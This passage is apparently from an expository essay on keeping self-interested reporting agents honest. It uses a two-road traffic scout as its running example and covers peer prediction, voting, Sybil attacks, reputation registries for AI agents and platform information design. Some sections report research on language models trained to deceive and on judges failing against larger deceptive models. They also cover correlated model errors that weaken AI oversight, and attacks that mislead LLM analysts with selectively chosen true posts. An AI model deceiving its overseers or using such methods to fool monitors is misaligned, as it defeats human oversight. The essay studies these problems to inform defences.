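Peer prediction can also serve as a training signal. In Qiu, Carroll and Allen's *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), a model gets a higher reward if its answer helps a third model predict another model's answer. In the two-scout example, one honest accident report raises the probability of a second from 26% to 65%, and the reward is the logarithm of the ratio between those probabilities. The third model can be much weaker than the models it scores. Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter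 model to deceive, then restored most of its lost truthfulness using rewards from a model with only 0.135 billion parameters.

They also compared the method with the usual practice of having a model judge answers directly. The judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, whereas peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times larger. The peer-prediction score was the whole training reward in these experiments, so the results do not show whether a model trained this way would remain honest if its owner later gave it a reason to lie.

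### When the lie pays outside the scheme

Most peer-prediction theory assumes that reporters care only about what the scheme pays them. Han and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and suggest that their analysis might extend to reporters with other interests if the platform knew those interests exactly. The scout cares mainly about its travel time, so the scheme's payment must be large enough to outweigh that interest.

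Under the beyond-chance scheme, a scout that sees a clear road but reports an accident loses 0.277 points on average if the other scout is honest. To outweigh a gain of 15 minutes from the false report, each point must be worth at least 54 minutes. Honest scouts would then earn the equivalent of about 11 minutes per report, more than the 5.4 minutes they need to report rather than stay silent. The platform could provide rewards of this size for a road with hundreds of drivers.

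But the other scout may also be driving to the same place. If both report the opposite of what they see, each still earns its 11 minutes' worth and saves about 15 minutes on the road for as long as drivers believe the reports. Both scouts therefore do better by lying together than by being honest. Larger payments do not help, because honest and lying pairs receive them equally. If only one scout went back to reporting honestly, it would lose money because its reports would disagree with its partner's. Once drivers realised what was happening, they would ignore the reports, but the platform would still be paying for them.

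An audit protects against joint lies because the fine depends on the state of the road, not on what another scout reported. The platform can get part of the same protection by choosing reporters with different interests. A roadside sensor gains nothing from an empty road, and a van with a delivery on B benefits when other drivers stay on A. If the scout's report must match the sensor's, the scout cannot profit from a joint lie, but the platform has to trust whoever runs the sensor.

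## Cross-checking, reputation and identity

A platform that pays for accurate reports has to know roughly how much each reporter would gain by lying. Many networks avoid this problem by using rules about whose reports to trust. These rules can involve comparing reports, tracking who has been wrong before, or accepting reports only from identifiable senders. Such rules make up a network's trust architecture, which determines whose reports count, how they are checked and what happens when one is false.

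### A second scout on road A

Cross-checking means comparing reports of the same fact from different sources before acting on any of them. Suppose a second scout also sees road A and always reports honestly. If the first scout lies, drivers hear one "accident" and one "clear". If they consider the scouts equally reliable, the two reports cancel out. Drivers still put the chance of an accident at one in five, and 55% of them take A, as they would without any news.

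The lone liar now gains less because it can no longer send drivers the wrong way, though it can still stop them from learning anything. On a clear day it crosses A in 21 minutes instead of the 25 it would take if it had been honest, so the lie saves 4 minutes, down from 15. After an accident it takes B in 29 minutes instead of 40, which saves 11. The average saving is 5.4 minutes a day, the same as a single scout gets by staying silent.

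When the scouts disagree, one of them is wrong. If the platform sends an inspector to A on exactly those mornings, it catches every lie that the honest scout contradicts, and a fine worth 11 minutes is enough, compared with five hours when it checks one report in twenty at random. However, the inspector would often find only an honest mistake, because two honest scouts that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, disagree on 18% of mornings.

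### Majorities and medians

Three scouts can settle a disagreement by majority vote. If all of them see the road perfectly and only one lies, the other two outvote it and it gains nothing. In general, 2f + 1 reporters are enough to outvote f liars. But honest scouts also make mistakes, and a mistake can give the liar's report a majority. In the table, honest scouts are right 90% of the time and err independently, while the liar knows the true state of A.

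| Scouts | Majority wrong, all honest | Majority wrong, one liar |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 1.6% |

If drivers follow the majority of scouts, a liar among three scouts gets the outcome it wants on an extra 16% of mornings, which saves it about 2.4 minutes a day. A liar among seven scouts saves about 12 seconds a day.

Voting limits what a scout can gain by lying but gives it no reason to be honest. A scout's vote matters only when the others are evenly split, and a lie then saves it 15 minutes. Otherwise the lie has no effect. A scout that cares only about its own journey should therefore always lie, and if they all do, the vote is worthless. For voting to work, most of the reporters must be honest for some other reason, such as roadside sensors that have no journey to make.

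The median, the middle value when the reports are in order, is the counterpart of a majority vote for numerical reports. Suppose four honest scouts report that road A takes 24, 25, 26 and 27 minutes, and a fifth reports 600. The mean is about 140 minutes, which would lead all drivers to avoid the road. The median is 26, compared with 25.5 without the liar. As long as fewer than half of the reporters lie, the median stays between the lowest and highest honest reports.

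### Agreement without a platform

When cars talk directly to one another, instead of sending every report to a platform that can publish a single tally, a liar can tell different cars different things. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) that honest agents can be sure of reaching the same decision only if more than two thirds of all the agents are honest, so coping with f liars takes at least 3f + 1 agents. Engineers call a system Byzantine fault tolerant if it reaches agreement despite such liars.

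In a group of three agents, one liar can stop the two honest agents from agreeing. Suppose a scout tells the first car "accident" and the second car "clear", and the cars then compare what they heard. The second car tells the first that the scout reported a clear road. The first car would receive the same messages if the scout had honestly reported an accident to both and the second car were lying. In that case it should act on "accident", and because it can't tell the two cases apart, it must do so here too. By the same reasoning, the second car acts on "clear", so the two honest cars disagree.

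Digital signatures remove this difficulty. The second car can pass on the scout's signed message, so the first car has two contradictory messages that only the scout could have signed. Lamport and colleagues showed that when nobody can forge a signature, honest agents can agree no matter how many liars there are.

A fault-tolerant agreement protocol is little help against this scout. On a clear day the scout wants every driver off road A, so it sends them all the same lie, and the protocol ensures that they all receive it. To learn the truth about A, the cars still need more honest witnesses than dishonest ones.

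### Witnesses that make the same mistakes

The figures for majority votes hold only if the scouts' errors are independent. Three copies of one program looking at the same scene make the same mistakes, so their majority is wrong on 10% of mornings, as often as a single scout. If they also have the same instructions, whatever leads one to lie will probably lead the others to lie too.

Cross-checking with models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined pairs of models that had both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, these pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs from the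 same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did pairs of accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar result for forecasts. On 568 yes-or-no questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. If n reporters have equally large errors with correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent reporters. With a correlation of 0.78, three reporters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more with the same error size and correlation could never raise that number above about 1.3. The exact correlation is uncertain because some of the models may have seen the answers to some questions in training.

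These models are no longer the newest, but the mistakes of more capable models may not be more independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities grew, and that harder questions explained little of the trend.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that any claim that models agree too much depends on a baseline. Two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than their accuracy alone predicts, even if neither has influenced the other. The choice of baseline matters when deciding whether the models are at fault, but it matters less to a platform counting votes. If low sun on one bend makes every camera report a crash that didn't happen, the majority is wrong whatever the reason for the agreement.

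### True reports and a false picture

Cross-checking looks for false statements, but a group of agents can mislead others without making any. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines such an attack as one in which each published item is true on its own, but together the items make a false explanation seem more likely than the true one.

The researchers tested this in a simulated social network, using true posts about six news events that had once been the subject of false rumours. Several accounts controlled by one party published a selection of these posts, and language models acting as neutral analysts read them and drew conclusions. Across 14 models, the analysts adopted the intended false conclusion in roughly 70 to 75% of cases on average, though individual models ranged from 42 to 92%. In two small comparisons, asking a model to reason step by step raised the rate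 by 3 to 5 percentage points.

A majority vote among analysts and an AI judge with access to the original posts both accepted the false conclusion more than half the time, although the judge did slightly better. The analysts had all read the same selection, so their vote counted the same misleading evidence several times.

The scout could use the same method on a clear morning. Suppose it knows several true facts, such as that a police car is parked beside A, and each is twice as likely on a morning with an accident as on one without. A driver who initially puts the chance of an accident at 20% and treats the facts as independent will raise it to 67% after three facts and 80% after four. A empties at 75%, so the scout can empty it with four true statements instead of one lie.

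The driver wrongly treats the facts that the scout chose as a random sample. The platform can prevent this by asking every scout the same narrow question, such as how many minutes it took to cross A, and publishing only the answers. Hu and colleagues suggest other defences, including tracing which evidence supports each step of a conclusion, but did not test any.

### Why a bad reputation suits the scout

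A reputation system scores each reporter on the accuracy of its past reports, and the score determines how much others rely on its next one. This deters lying when the reporter benefits from being trusted. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) cites two studies of eBay suggesting that negative comments lower the prices a seller can get for some goods.

The scout is in the opposite position, since being ignored saves it 5.4 minutes a day. A score could even make matters worse. Suppose the platform starts to act on a scout's reports after nine correct ones in a row and stops after a false one. The nine honest reports add no time to the scout's trips, because nobody acts on them, and on the tenth morning it lies. Over the ten days it averages 21.6 minutes and the other drivers 30.4, compared with 29 if there were no reports.

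A stronger penalty is exclusion, where the platform refuses the liar's reports and stops sending it anyone else's. In the two-road example, exclusion doesn't lengthen the scout's average trip, even if another scout takes over and keeps everyone else informed. Informed drivers need 25 minutes on a clear day and 40 after an accident. Road B takes the same time on those days, so an excluded driver can take B every morning without any reports and still average 28 minutes.

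This happens because drivers who hear that A is clear crowd onto it until it is no quicker than B, and because B never has accidents. If B also had accidents that added 40 minutes on one day in five, but never on the same day as A, informed drivers would average 29 minutes. An excluded driver who could see neither road would do best by always taking A, and would average 31. For agents that take turns as scout and depend on others the rest of the time, exclusion would therefore lengthen the daily trip by an average of 2 minutes. It would have to last eight days to outweigh the 15 minutes gained from one lie, or 38 days if the platform detected only one lie in five. A scout that could see A every morning would still lose nothing from exclusion, because A is the better road whenever it is clear.

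The platform can also attach another benefit to membership, such as a reserved charging bay. Suppose it catches one lie in five and excludes the liar for 30 days. If another scout keeps the drivers informed, membership must be worth at least 2.5 minutes a day to deter a lie. If nobody replaces the excluded scout, the other drivers stop getting reports and the scout travels faster, so membership must be worth at least 7.9 minutes a day.

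### Starting again under a new name

Exclusion works only if the liar cannot return under a new name. Friedman and Resnick studied a large population whose members meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the other loses 1. Everyone can see the record of play under each name, and newcomers replace a share α of the players in each round.

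If names are permanent, players can punish anyone who has just cheated and cooperate with everyone else, and with this strategy almost all of them cooperate. But if players can freely take new names, a cheater can change its name and others will cooperate with it as they would with any newcomer.

Cooperation can survive in this model if newcomers cooperate with established players who sometimes cheat them. When a tenth of the players leave each round, established players have to cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings to deter players from starting over as newcomers. This reduces the average payoff by α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each round, or about 5% in this case. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does noticeably better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Under a gentler rule, established players would mistreat newcomers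 only after a round in which someone had cheated, but in a large population someone makes a mistake in almost every round.

Traffic platforms could impose dues by ignoring new accounts for their first few weeks. The scout would welcome being ignored, so its dues would have to take another form, such as an entry fee.

A lie that saves 15 minutes is worth $9 to the shopper from the earlier auction example and $30 to the surgeon. If the platform detects every lie and closes the liar's account, a $30 account fee deters both. But if everyone needs an account to read the reports, honest drivers have to pay the fee too. The reports save each driver about a minute a day. That is worth 60 cents to the shopper, who would need 50 days to recover the fee. Friedman and Resnick make the general point that a fee may keep poorer participants out and still be too low to deter the richest.

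They preferred "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary checks each person's real identity and certifies only one pseudonym per person for each community. A technique called a blind signature lets it do this without learning which pseudonym it has certified, much as someone could sign a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper without seeing the letter. A person excluded under that pseudonym could return only under an uncertified name, which others would have reason to distrust. For the scout, however, this would make exclusion permanent but no more harmful.

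### Many names at once

A dishonest agent with several identities can also use them all at once to win a majority vote, which is called a Sybil attack. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), showed that such attacks are always possible without a central authority, except under unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources and coordination. For example, a network might try to expose fake accounts by requiring every account to solve a hard puzzle at the same time. But an agent with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest honest member could solve a hundred puzzles. If the network tested accounts at different times, even one ordinary computer could pass every test.

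A central authority can stop a Sybil attack by giving each party exactly one certificate. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that in practice someone has to check that nobody gets two, usually by hand or in person, and that the authority must also cancel lost and stolen certificates. Checking is easier for cars than for programs because governments already register cars individually, but with one certificate per car, someone who owns 40 vans would still get 40 votes.

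Some systems try to do without certificates by checking who vouches for whom. In 2005, Cheng and Friedman proved that this cannot work if the reputation score is symmetric. Traupman explains that a symmetric score stays the same when members swap labels. An attacker can build a fake copy of the whole network, with a false account for each real one. The copy has the same pattern of recommendations as the original, so under a symmetric score, the most trusted member and its false counterpart must have the same score.

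Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) note in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that Cheng and Friedman also showed certain asymmetric scores to be Sybil-proof. An asymmetric score measures trust from a particular starting point, such as the driver deciding whether to believe a report. One way to do this is to treat trust as a flow through links of limited capacity. False accounts can give one another unlimited trust, but trust from honest members can reach them only through the few links that honest members have made to them.

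In the two-road example, a link's capacity could be the number of drivers that a report may divert. Suppose the links from honest accounts to the scout and all its false accounts have a total capacity of 20 drivers. The scout can then move only 20 of 1,000 drivers off A, saving itself 24 seconds, however many accounts it creates. The same limit applies to an honest stranger who reports a real accident, so most drivers would still run into the queue.

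### Phones that have met

Wang and colleagues, whose simulated cars created false jams on Waze, proposed links between phones that a program cannot fake. The map service asks one phone to broadcast a random string as the name of a Wi-Fi network, and a second phone proves that it is nearby by returning the string. In tests between cars at about 65 mph, this worked 98% of the time when the cars were less than 80 metres apart and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres.

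Over months, these encounters form a graph that connects real phones. An algorithm starts short random walks from a few trusted points, such as hotel Wi-Fi, and ranks each account by how often the walks reach it, adjusted for its number of links. Simulated cars can link to each other freely, but they connect to the rest of the graph only through phones that the attacker physically drives around, so few walks reach them.

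The researchers tested the ranking on a simulated graph of 10,000 real users and 1,000 false ones. They measured the chance that a random false account ranks below a random real one, which is 100% for a perfect ranking and 50% for random guessing. When all the false accounts were connected through one real phone, the figure stayed above 98%, even if that phone had 50,000 links to honest users. It fell to 50% only when the false accounts were connected through at least 500 phones. Smaller groups of false accounts were harder to find, and the figure was 90% for 20 accounts and 95% for 50.

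These results depend on a standard model of how people meet, and real cities may differ. The cost to the attacker also depends on each linking account needing its own phone. Even with a perfect ranking, flagging the lowest-ranked 10% of the 11,000 accounts would catch at least 100 honest users. These would probably include drivers on quiet roads, who rarely meet another user.

### What a signature proves

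Certificates and proximity tests establish who is reporting, or at least that a real device is. A digital signature then ties each report to its sender. The sender signs with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the report and that nobody has changed it since. The scout can still sign a false report, such as "accident" when the road is clear. But a rival can't forge reports in the scout's name, and the scout can't deny its own, so the platform knows whom to fine.

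Signing messages still leaves room for deception, as internet routing shows. The internet's separate networks announce to their neighbours which paths they can offer to each destination. In a proposed secure version of the routing protocol, networks sign these announcements, so a network cannot advertise a path that its neighbour never offered. It can still advertise one genuine path and send the traffic along another.

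In *Rationality and Traffic Attraction* (2008), Goldberg, Halevi and colleagues examined when networks have a reason to do this. Earlier work had assumed that each network cares only about where its own outgoing traffic goes. But many networks also want to attract incoming traffic, because others pay them to carry it. Like the scout, such a network would lie to influence where others send their traffic. The researchers found that, once this motive is included, signed announcements no longer ensure honesty unless routing policies are also restricted in ways they themselves considered quite unrealistic.

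*Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in which vehicles and roadside units exchange sensor data, detected objects and intentions, although most evaluation so far has been in simulation or on recorded data. The main American design for securing such messages gives each car a batch of certificates, typically 20 a week, that don't reveal its identity. The car switches between them to avoid being tracked, but a tampered car could use them to pose as 20 cars at once.

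Misbehaviour detection is meant to catch senders that abuse valid certificates. Receiving cars look for impossible claims, such as two vehicles in the same place or a speed that does not match successive positions, and report suspicious messages to an authority. The authority can revoke all of a car's certificates, and other cars then discard its messages. These checks work best on claims about the sender's own position and movement. A false report of an accident further along A contains no impossible claim, and the drivers who could disprove it have already turned onto B. Revocation might still deter a car's owner more than disbelief deters the scout, because other cars would also ignore the car's messages at blind junctions, where they help prevent collisions.

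### Registries for AI agents

Agents that trade services online have no official identifiers, and in 2026 many of them began to use public registries. The best documented is ERC-8004, a standard for recording agents' identities and ratings on blockchains (shared public ledgers). For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three of these ledgers (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base) from the launch in late January to 13 May. They found about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 ratings. Only 3 to 15% of the agents, depending on the ledger, had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

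The standard forbids owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can do so from a new account. The standard also does not require reviewers to have dealt with the agent, and at least 98.7% of ratings on each ledger included no evidence of a payment or a task. Xiong and colleagues looked for reviewer accounts that had received their first funds from the same source and flagged them as probable Sybils.

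| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical cost of lifting an agent's score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Shared funding does not prove manipulation, since a company might supply the first funds for many independent customers. Where an agent also had other ratings, the flagged ones typically raised its average by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, so some of the activity may have been automated filler. Xiong and colleagues did not establish that anyone lost money because of it. Still, a buyer on Base who relied on these scores would mostly be relying on reviewers whose independence is in doubt.

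An attack costs so little partly because the registry's built-in summary is a mean. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. The registry would have accepted a single rating of about −155,000, which would have reduced that average to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would stop such extreme values but not ordinary inflation. An agent with four ratings averaging 85 could reach an average of 90 with two more ratings of 100.

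Xiong and colleagues recommend combining ratings with a median or a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values. That would keep a single false rating from distorting the score, but a median fails once more than half of the ratings are false. On two of the ledgers, flagged reviewers supplied over nine tenths of the ratings. Their other proposals address this by limiting the influence of each funding source, tying ratings to verified transactions and requiring a deposit. Proof of payment would not be enough by itself, because an owner could pay its own agent from a second account and get the money back.

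Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) report in *AgentValve* that blockchain markets had more than 550,000 registered agent identities by October 2026. They propose replacing the public score with a flow of trust, measured in money. Before an agent can pay a stranger, a path of trust links between them must have enough unused capacity to cover the payment. The payment reserves that capacity. A good review releases it, and a bad one removes it permanently. Honest agents therefore can't lose more in total to a group of fraudsters than the capacity of the links leading to that group.

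A malicious buyer could try to destroy trust between honest agents by leaving bad reviews. It must first build capacity by paying honest sellers, and the protocol limits path length. With paths of at most four links, the buyer can destroy at most three dollars of capacity between honest agents for every dollar it pays honest sellers. In tests on a network derived from real Ethereum transactions, losses stayed within the limit even with 10,000 false identities, and authorizing a typical payment cost between 4 and 21 cents.

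Zhang and colleagues' method starts from a set of accounts assumed to be honest and derives all other trust in the network from them. Its guarantee is therefore only as reliable as the judgement of whoever selects those accounts.

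## Whether the platform that pools the reports can be trusted

Fines, scores and auctions keep agents honest only if whoever runs them applies the rules as announced. With a central platform, drivers no longer hear from the scout or from one another, so any false report that reaches them comes through the platform. This helps only if drivers can trust the platform, and even an operator whose only goal is shorter trips has a reason to mislead them.

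### A well-meaning lie

Suppose the platform knows whether there is an accident on road A and publishes a probability of one, which drivers believe. If it falsely reported a 12.5% risk on a clear day, it would produce the planner's split and cut the average trip from 25 minutes to 24.375.

After an accident, the platform prefers to understate the risk. If it claims a risk of 62.5%, one driver in eight stays on A, and the average trip falls from 40 minutes to 39.375. The drivers who stay on A take 52.5 minutes, but would have taken 40 if the warning had been honest. Over all days, the two lies reduce the average from 28 minutes to 27.375.

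The platform is tempted to misreport only because it can distort its message slightly. If it could post only "clear" or "accident", posting the wrong one would make the average trip longer.

Brown (2022), in *Providing Slowdown Information to Improve Selfish Routing*, also finds that a planner may do best by exaggerating. In the model, drivers dislike both long trips and being slowed down by traffic, and the platform shows them how much slower each road is than when empty. A driver with a sensitivity of 0.4 puts 40% of the weight on this slowdown and 60% on total travel time. Suppose the roads are parallel, travel times are straight-line functions of traffic, and every road would be in use anyway. If sensitivities lie between β_L and β_U, the best display multiplies the true slowdown by 1/(β_L + β_U). When every driver has a sensitivity of 0.4, the platform should overstate slowdowns by a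 quarter, which on a clear day would put exactly 62.5% of the drivers on A.

Brown's drivers act on a gut feeling and never ask whether the display is accurate. Drivers who kept records would soon notice if the platform published false probabilities. For example, the platform might put the chance of an accident at 12.5% on twelve mornings and 62.5% on three others. If those figures were accurate, there would be a less than 5% chance of seeing no accidents on the twelve mornings and an accident on each of the three, yet a lying platform produces this pattern every time. By then its lies have saved the average driver about nine minutes. If drivers then ignore the platform, they each lose a minute a day compared with honest reporting, which cancels the saving within ten days.

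### When drivers know the policy

A platform might still influence drivers who know exactly what it is doing. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) analyse a sender who chooses what signal a receiver will get, and derive when the sender gains from doing so. The sender commits in advance to a rule for its messages and the receiver knows that rule, as with the routers that fixed their rates of false alarms. The sender can make beliefs more or less certain but cannot shift them on average, so the accident probabilities that drivers infer must still average one in five. Information design is economists' name for the wider problem of choosing who learns what in order to influence what they do.

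In the two-road example, if a public message leads drivers to infer an accident probability of r, their equilibrium travel time is the smaller of 25 + 20r and 40 minutes. This time rises linearly with r until road A empties at r = 0.75, then stays flat. The curve is concave, so a straight line between any two of its points never passes above it. Full disclosure therefore gives the lowest average time across messages, because it moves r to either 0 or 1.

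Even a few deliberate false alarms remove most of the benefit of the warnings. Suppose the platform warns drivers after every accident and also on one clear day in sixteen. Four warnings in five are then true, which is enough to make all drivers avoid A, but the average trip rises from 28 minutes to 28.75. If the platform instead gives false warnings on one clear day in four, only half of all warnings are true, and the average trip takes 29 minutes, the same as with no information.

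In *Strategic Information Provision in Routing Games*, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis study a safe road and a risky one, and show that the effect of public disclosure depends on the shape of the travel-time functions. If travel times are straight-line functions of traffic and both roads always carry some traffic, every public policy, including full disclosure and silence, gives the same average travel time. With curved functions, the best public policy may be to disclose everything or nothing, but disclosing part of the truth can beat both if the equilibrium travel time is concave over part of its range and convex over another.

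### Telling drivers different things

The platform can do better by sending each driver a private recommendation instead of telling everyone the same thing. Suppose it picks drivers at random, recommending road A to 62.5% of them on a clear day and to 12.5% after an accident. Drivers know these percentages but not whether there has been an accident today, so they have to decide whether to follow the recommendation.

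| Recommendation | Chance of an accident, given the recommendation | Expected time on A | Expected time on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 4.8% | 23.9 | 28.0 |
| Take B | 36.8% | 33.6 | 31.2 |

Both groups of drivers do best by obeying, so the average trip takes the planner's 27.375 minutes. On a clear day, a driver sent to B would have been five minutes quicker on A, but he cannot tell a clear day from one with an accident.

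A platform that only wants to shorten trips also has no reason to break its own rule on any particular morning if it makes private recommendations, because the split it recommends is already the best one for that morning. It would be tempted to break the rule if it published probabilities instead.

This does not work on every pair of roads. Tavafoghi and Teneketzis prove that recommendations can achieve the planner's split if and only if

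σ² ≥ 2|Δ| − Δ²

Here Δ is the average difference between the roads when empty, and σ is the standard deviation of the risky road's condition. Both are measured in units of the extra time a road takes when all the drivers use it, which is 20 minutes in the example. The roads differ by 2 minutes on average, so Δ has a magnitude of 0.1, and σ is 16 minutes, or 0.8. The condition holds easily, because 0.64 is well above 0.19. Tavafoghi and Teneketzis interpret it as comparing what the platform knows with how strongly drivers already prefer one road. If an accident added only 30 minutes to the trip on A, the condition would just hold, and private recommendations would still save the average driver a minute, while public news would save nothing. If an accident added less than that, drivers told to take B would start to disobey.

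Ambrogio and colleagues derive a more general condition that also covers networks whose routes share some links. They require recommendations to be fair, meaning that any two drivers making the same trip have the same chance of receiving each route.

### Roads that drivers are better off not knowing

*Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) shows that a platform that hides a shortcut from drivers is not necessarily acting in bad faith. In the paper's model, groups of drivers know different parts of the network, and each driver takes the quickest route they know. The paradox occurs when learning about an extra road makes a group's own trips slower.

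In one of their examples, drivers can take a direct road or a two-stage route through a midpoint, with two roads at each stage. If one unit of travel time is ten minutes, every trip at first takes 25 minutes. The larger group then learns of another road for the first stage, and some of its drivers move there. This slows the smaller group, which was already using that road, so all its drivers switch to the direct road. That road, which much of the larger group still uses, now takes 27.5 minutes, as does every other route in use.

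Acemoglu and colleagues prove exactly which networks can produce this paradox. A network is immune if it consists of one or more blocks joined end to end and, within each block, every route has at least one link that no other route uses. On any other network, some set of travel-time functions produces the paradox. Two parallel roads are immune, so telling drivers that A exists can never slow them down. Acemoglu and colleagues expect few real networks to be immune, but their theorem does not establish how often the paradox occurs on the rest.

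### When drivers have to do the looking

So far, we have assumed that the platform knows the state of A. In practice, it learns this from drivers, and its advice determines where they go. Full disclosure after an accident empties A, so nobody is there to report when the road has cleared. The planner's split keeps an eighth of the drivers on A, and they can report its condition.

*When Congestion Games Meet Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Li and Duan, 2023) models drivers who arrive one at a time and choose between a safe road and several risky ones. A risky road switches between good and bad conditions, and the platform learns its current condition only when someone drives on it. Each driver also leaves some congestion for the next. A discount factor ρ, below 1, sets how much each driver's delay counts relative to the previous driver's.

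If the platform shares everything, drivers take whichever road looks quickest. They avoid a road with a bad reputation even when a visit would help later drivers, and they crowd onto one with a good reputation. Li and Duan prove that the price of anarchy is then at least 1/(1 − ρ), or 20 when ρ is 0.95, and grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. If the platform hides everything, the price of anarchy is infinite, because drivers go by a road's long-run average and will join an enormous queue they cannot see.

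Their remedy, selective disclosure, always recommends the best road for drivers as a whole and normally hides current travel times. It reveals them only when it recommends the safe road but an uninformed driver would choose a risky one, so that seeing the queue deters the driver. This keeps the price of anarchy below 1/(1 − ρ/2), which is about 1.9 when ρ is 0.95 and never more than 2. In simulations with two risky roads, total cost averaged more than ten times the optimum under full sharing and less than twice the optimum under selective disclosure.

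The scheme relies on drivers who care only about the current trip and have no memory of earlier ones. Commuters do remember.

### Drivers who learn and compare notes

Tavafoghi and Teneketzis added a second day to study the effect of drivers' memory. In their simulations, the platform did as well with drivers who remembered only the recommendations they received as with drivers who remembered nothing. It did worse when drivers on the risky road saw its condition and that condition tended to persist. A driver told to take the safe road then has a reason to disobey, because seeing the risky road's condition will help him the next day. In one simulated case, the platform's best plan was to promise full disclosure on the second day so that no driver would take the risky road on the first day just to learn its condition.

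Drivers can also learn what the platform knows from the amount of traffic. If 62.5% of drivers take A when the road is clear and 12.5% take it when there is an accident, anyone who sees the road can tell which condition holds. When conditions persist, the platform may do best to recommend the same split in two different conditions. This makes traffic worse at first, but it keeps drivers from learning which condition holds, so the platform can still use that information later.

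A platform could stop advising drivers who disobey it. Tavafoghi and Teneketzis note that this would give the platform great power over patient drivers, but it would require tracking everyone's movements, and they leave it out of their analysis. Li and Duan (2024), in *To Optimize Human-in-the-loop Learning in Repeated Routing Games*, find that when drivers plan ahead and remember past trips, the price of anarchy can be arbitrarily large whether the platform shares or hides information. They propose a mechanism that randomizes each driver's recommendation according to what that driver has already seen, which also requires a record of where each driver has been, and they prove that it comes close to the optimum.

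Drivers may also disagree with the platform about how common accidents are. In the two-road example, drivers follow both recommendations if they believe the chance of an accident on a given day is between 12.5% and 62.5%. A driver who believes it is 10% will ignore advice to take B. *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games* (2026) studies how to design recommendations that drivers will still want to follow when their beliefs differ.

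For software agents, the more serious threat is probably that they compare recommendations. A fleet of 40 vans would receive about 25 recommendations to take A on a clear day and about 5 after an accident, so its owner could work out the state of the road and send every van down A when it was clear. The vans told to take B would each save almost five minutes. If all the drivers' agents pooled their recommendations, everybody would know the state of A and the average journey would return to 28 minutes. Sharing helps agents when they have no platform, but here it would remove the benefit of private advice.

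### Platforms that want users

Companies, not planners, run the main navigation apps. In *Strategic Information Platforms in Transportation Networks*, Tavafoghi, Shetty and colleagues study what such a company would disclose if it earned its money from advertising or subscriptions. A company that relies on advertising wants as many users as possible, so it may try to maximize the difference in travel time between users and non-users. It would then benefit from longer trips for non-users as well as shorter trips for users.

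Applied to the two roads, that objective turns out to be nearly harmless when there is only one platform:

| | Share on A, clear day | Share on A, accident day | Average for users | Average for a driver without the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's recommendations | 0.625 | 0.125 | 27.375 | 28.5 |
| Single platform, largest advantage for users | 0.65 | 0.15 | 27.4 | 29 |
| Full disclosure | 0.75 | 0 | 28 | 28 |

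Users of the single platform travel for a second and a half longer than they would under the planner. The platform would not choose full disclosure, because a driver without the app could then travel as fast as its users by always taking B.

But Tavafoghi and colleagues prove that when platforms with the same information compete, they all disclose everything, and those that charge a fee have to cut it to zero. The two-road example shows why. Suppose one driver switches to an app that reveals the state of A while everyone else follows the planner's recommendations. That driver takes A on clear days, which takes 22.5 minutes, and B after an accident, which takes 37.5. The driver's average trip is 25.5 minutes, nearly two minutes shorter than before. Every driver has the same reason to switch, but once they all have, their average trip is 28 minutes.

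Tavafoghi and colleagues conclude that competition between platforms can leave drivers worse off than a monopoly. Their numerical example does not support this. It lists total welfare as 1.88 with one advertising platform and 1.75 with several, but the paper's own formula gives 1.875 with several, so the two cases are equal. The conclusion does follow from their theorems when the risky road is equally likely to be better or worse than the safe one by the same amount. A single platform then chooses the split of drivers a planner would choose, while competing platforms still disclose everything.

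A rival with only a third of the drivers could restore the selfish split if the first platform kept sending 62.5% of its own users to A on clear days. In a simulation of a freeway and nearby streets, *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) found that traffic reached the selfish equilibrium once about 17% of drivers used a routing app.

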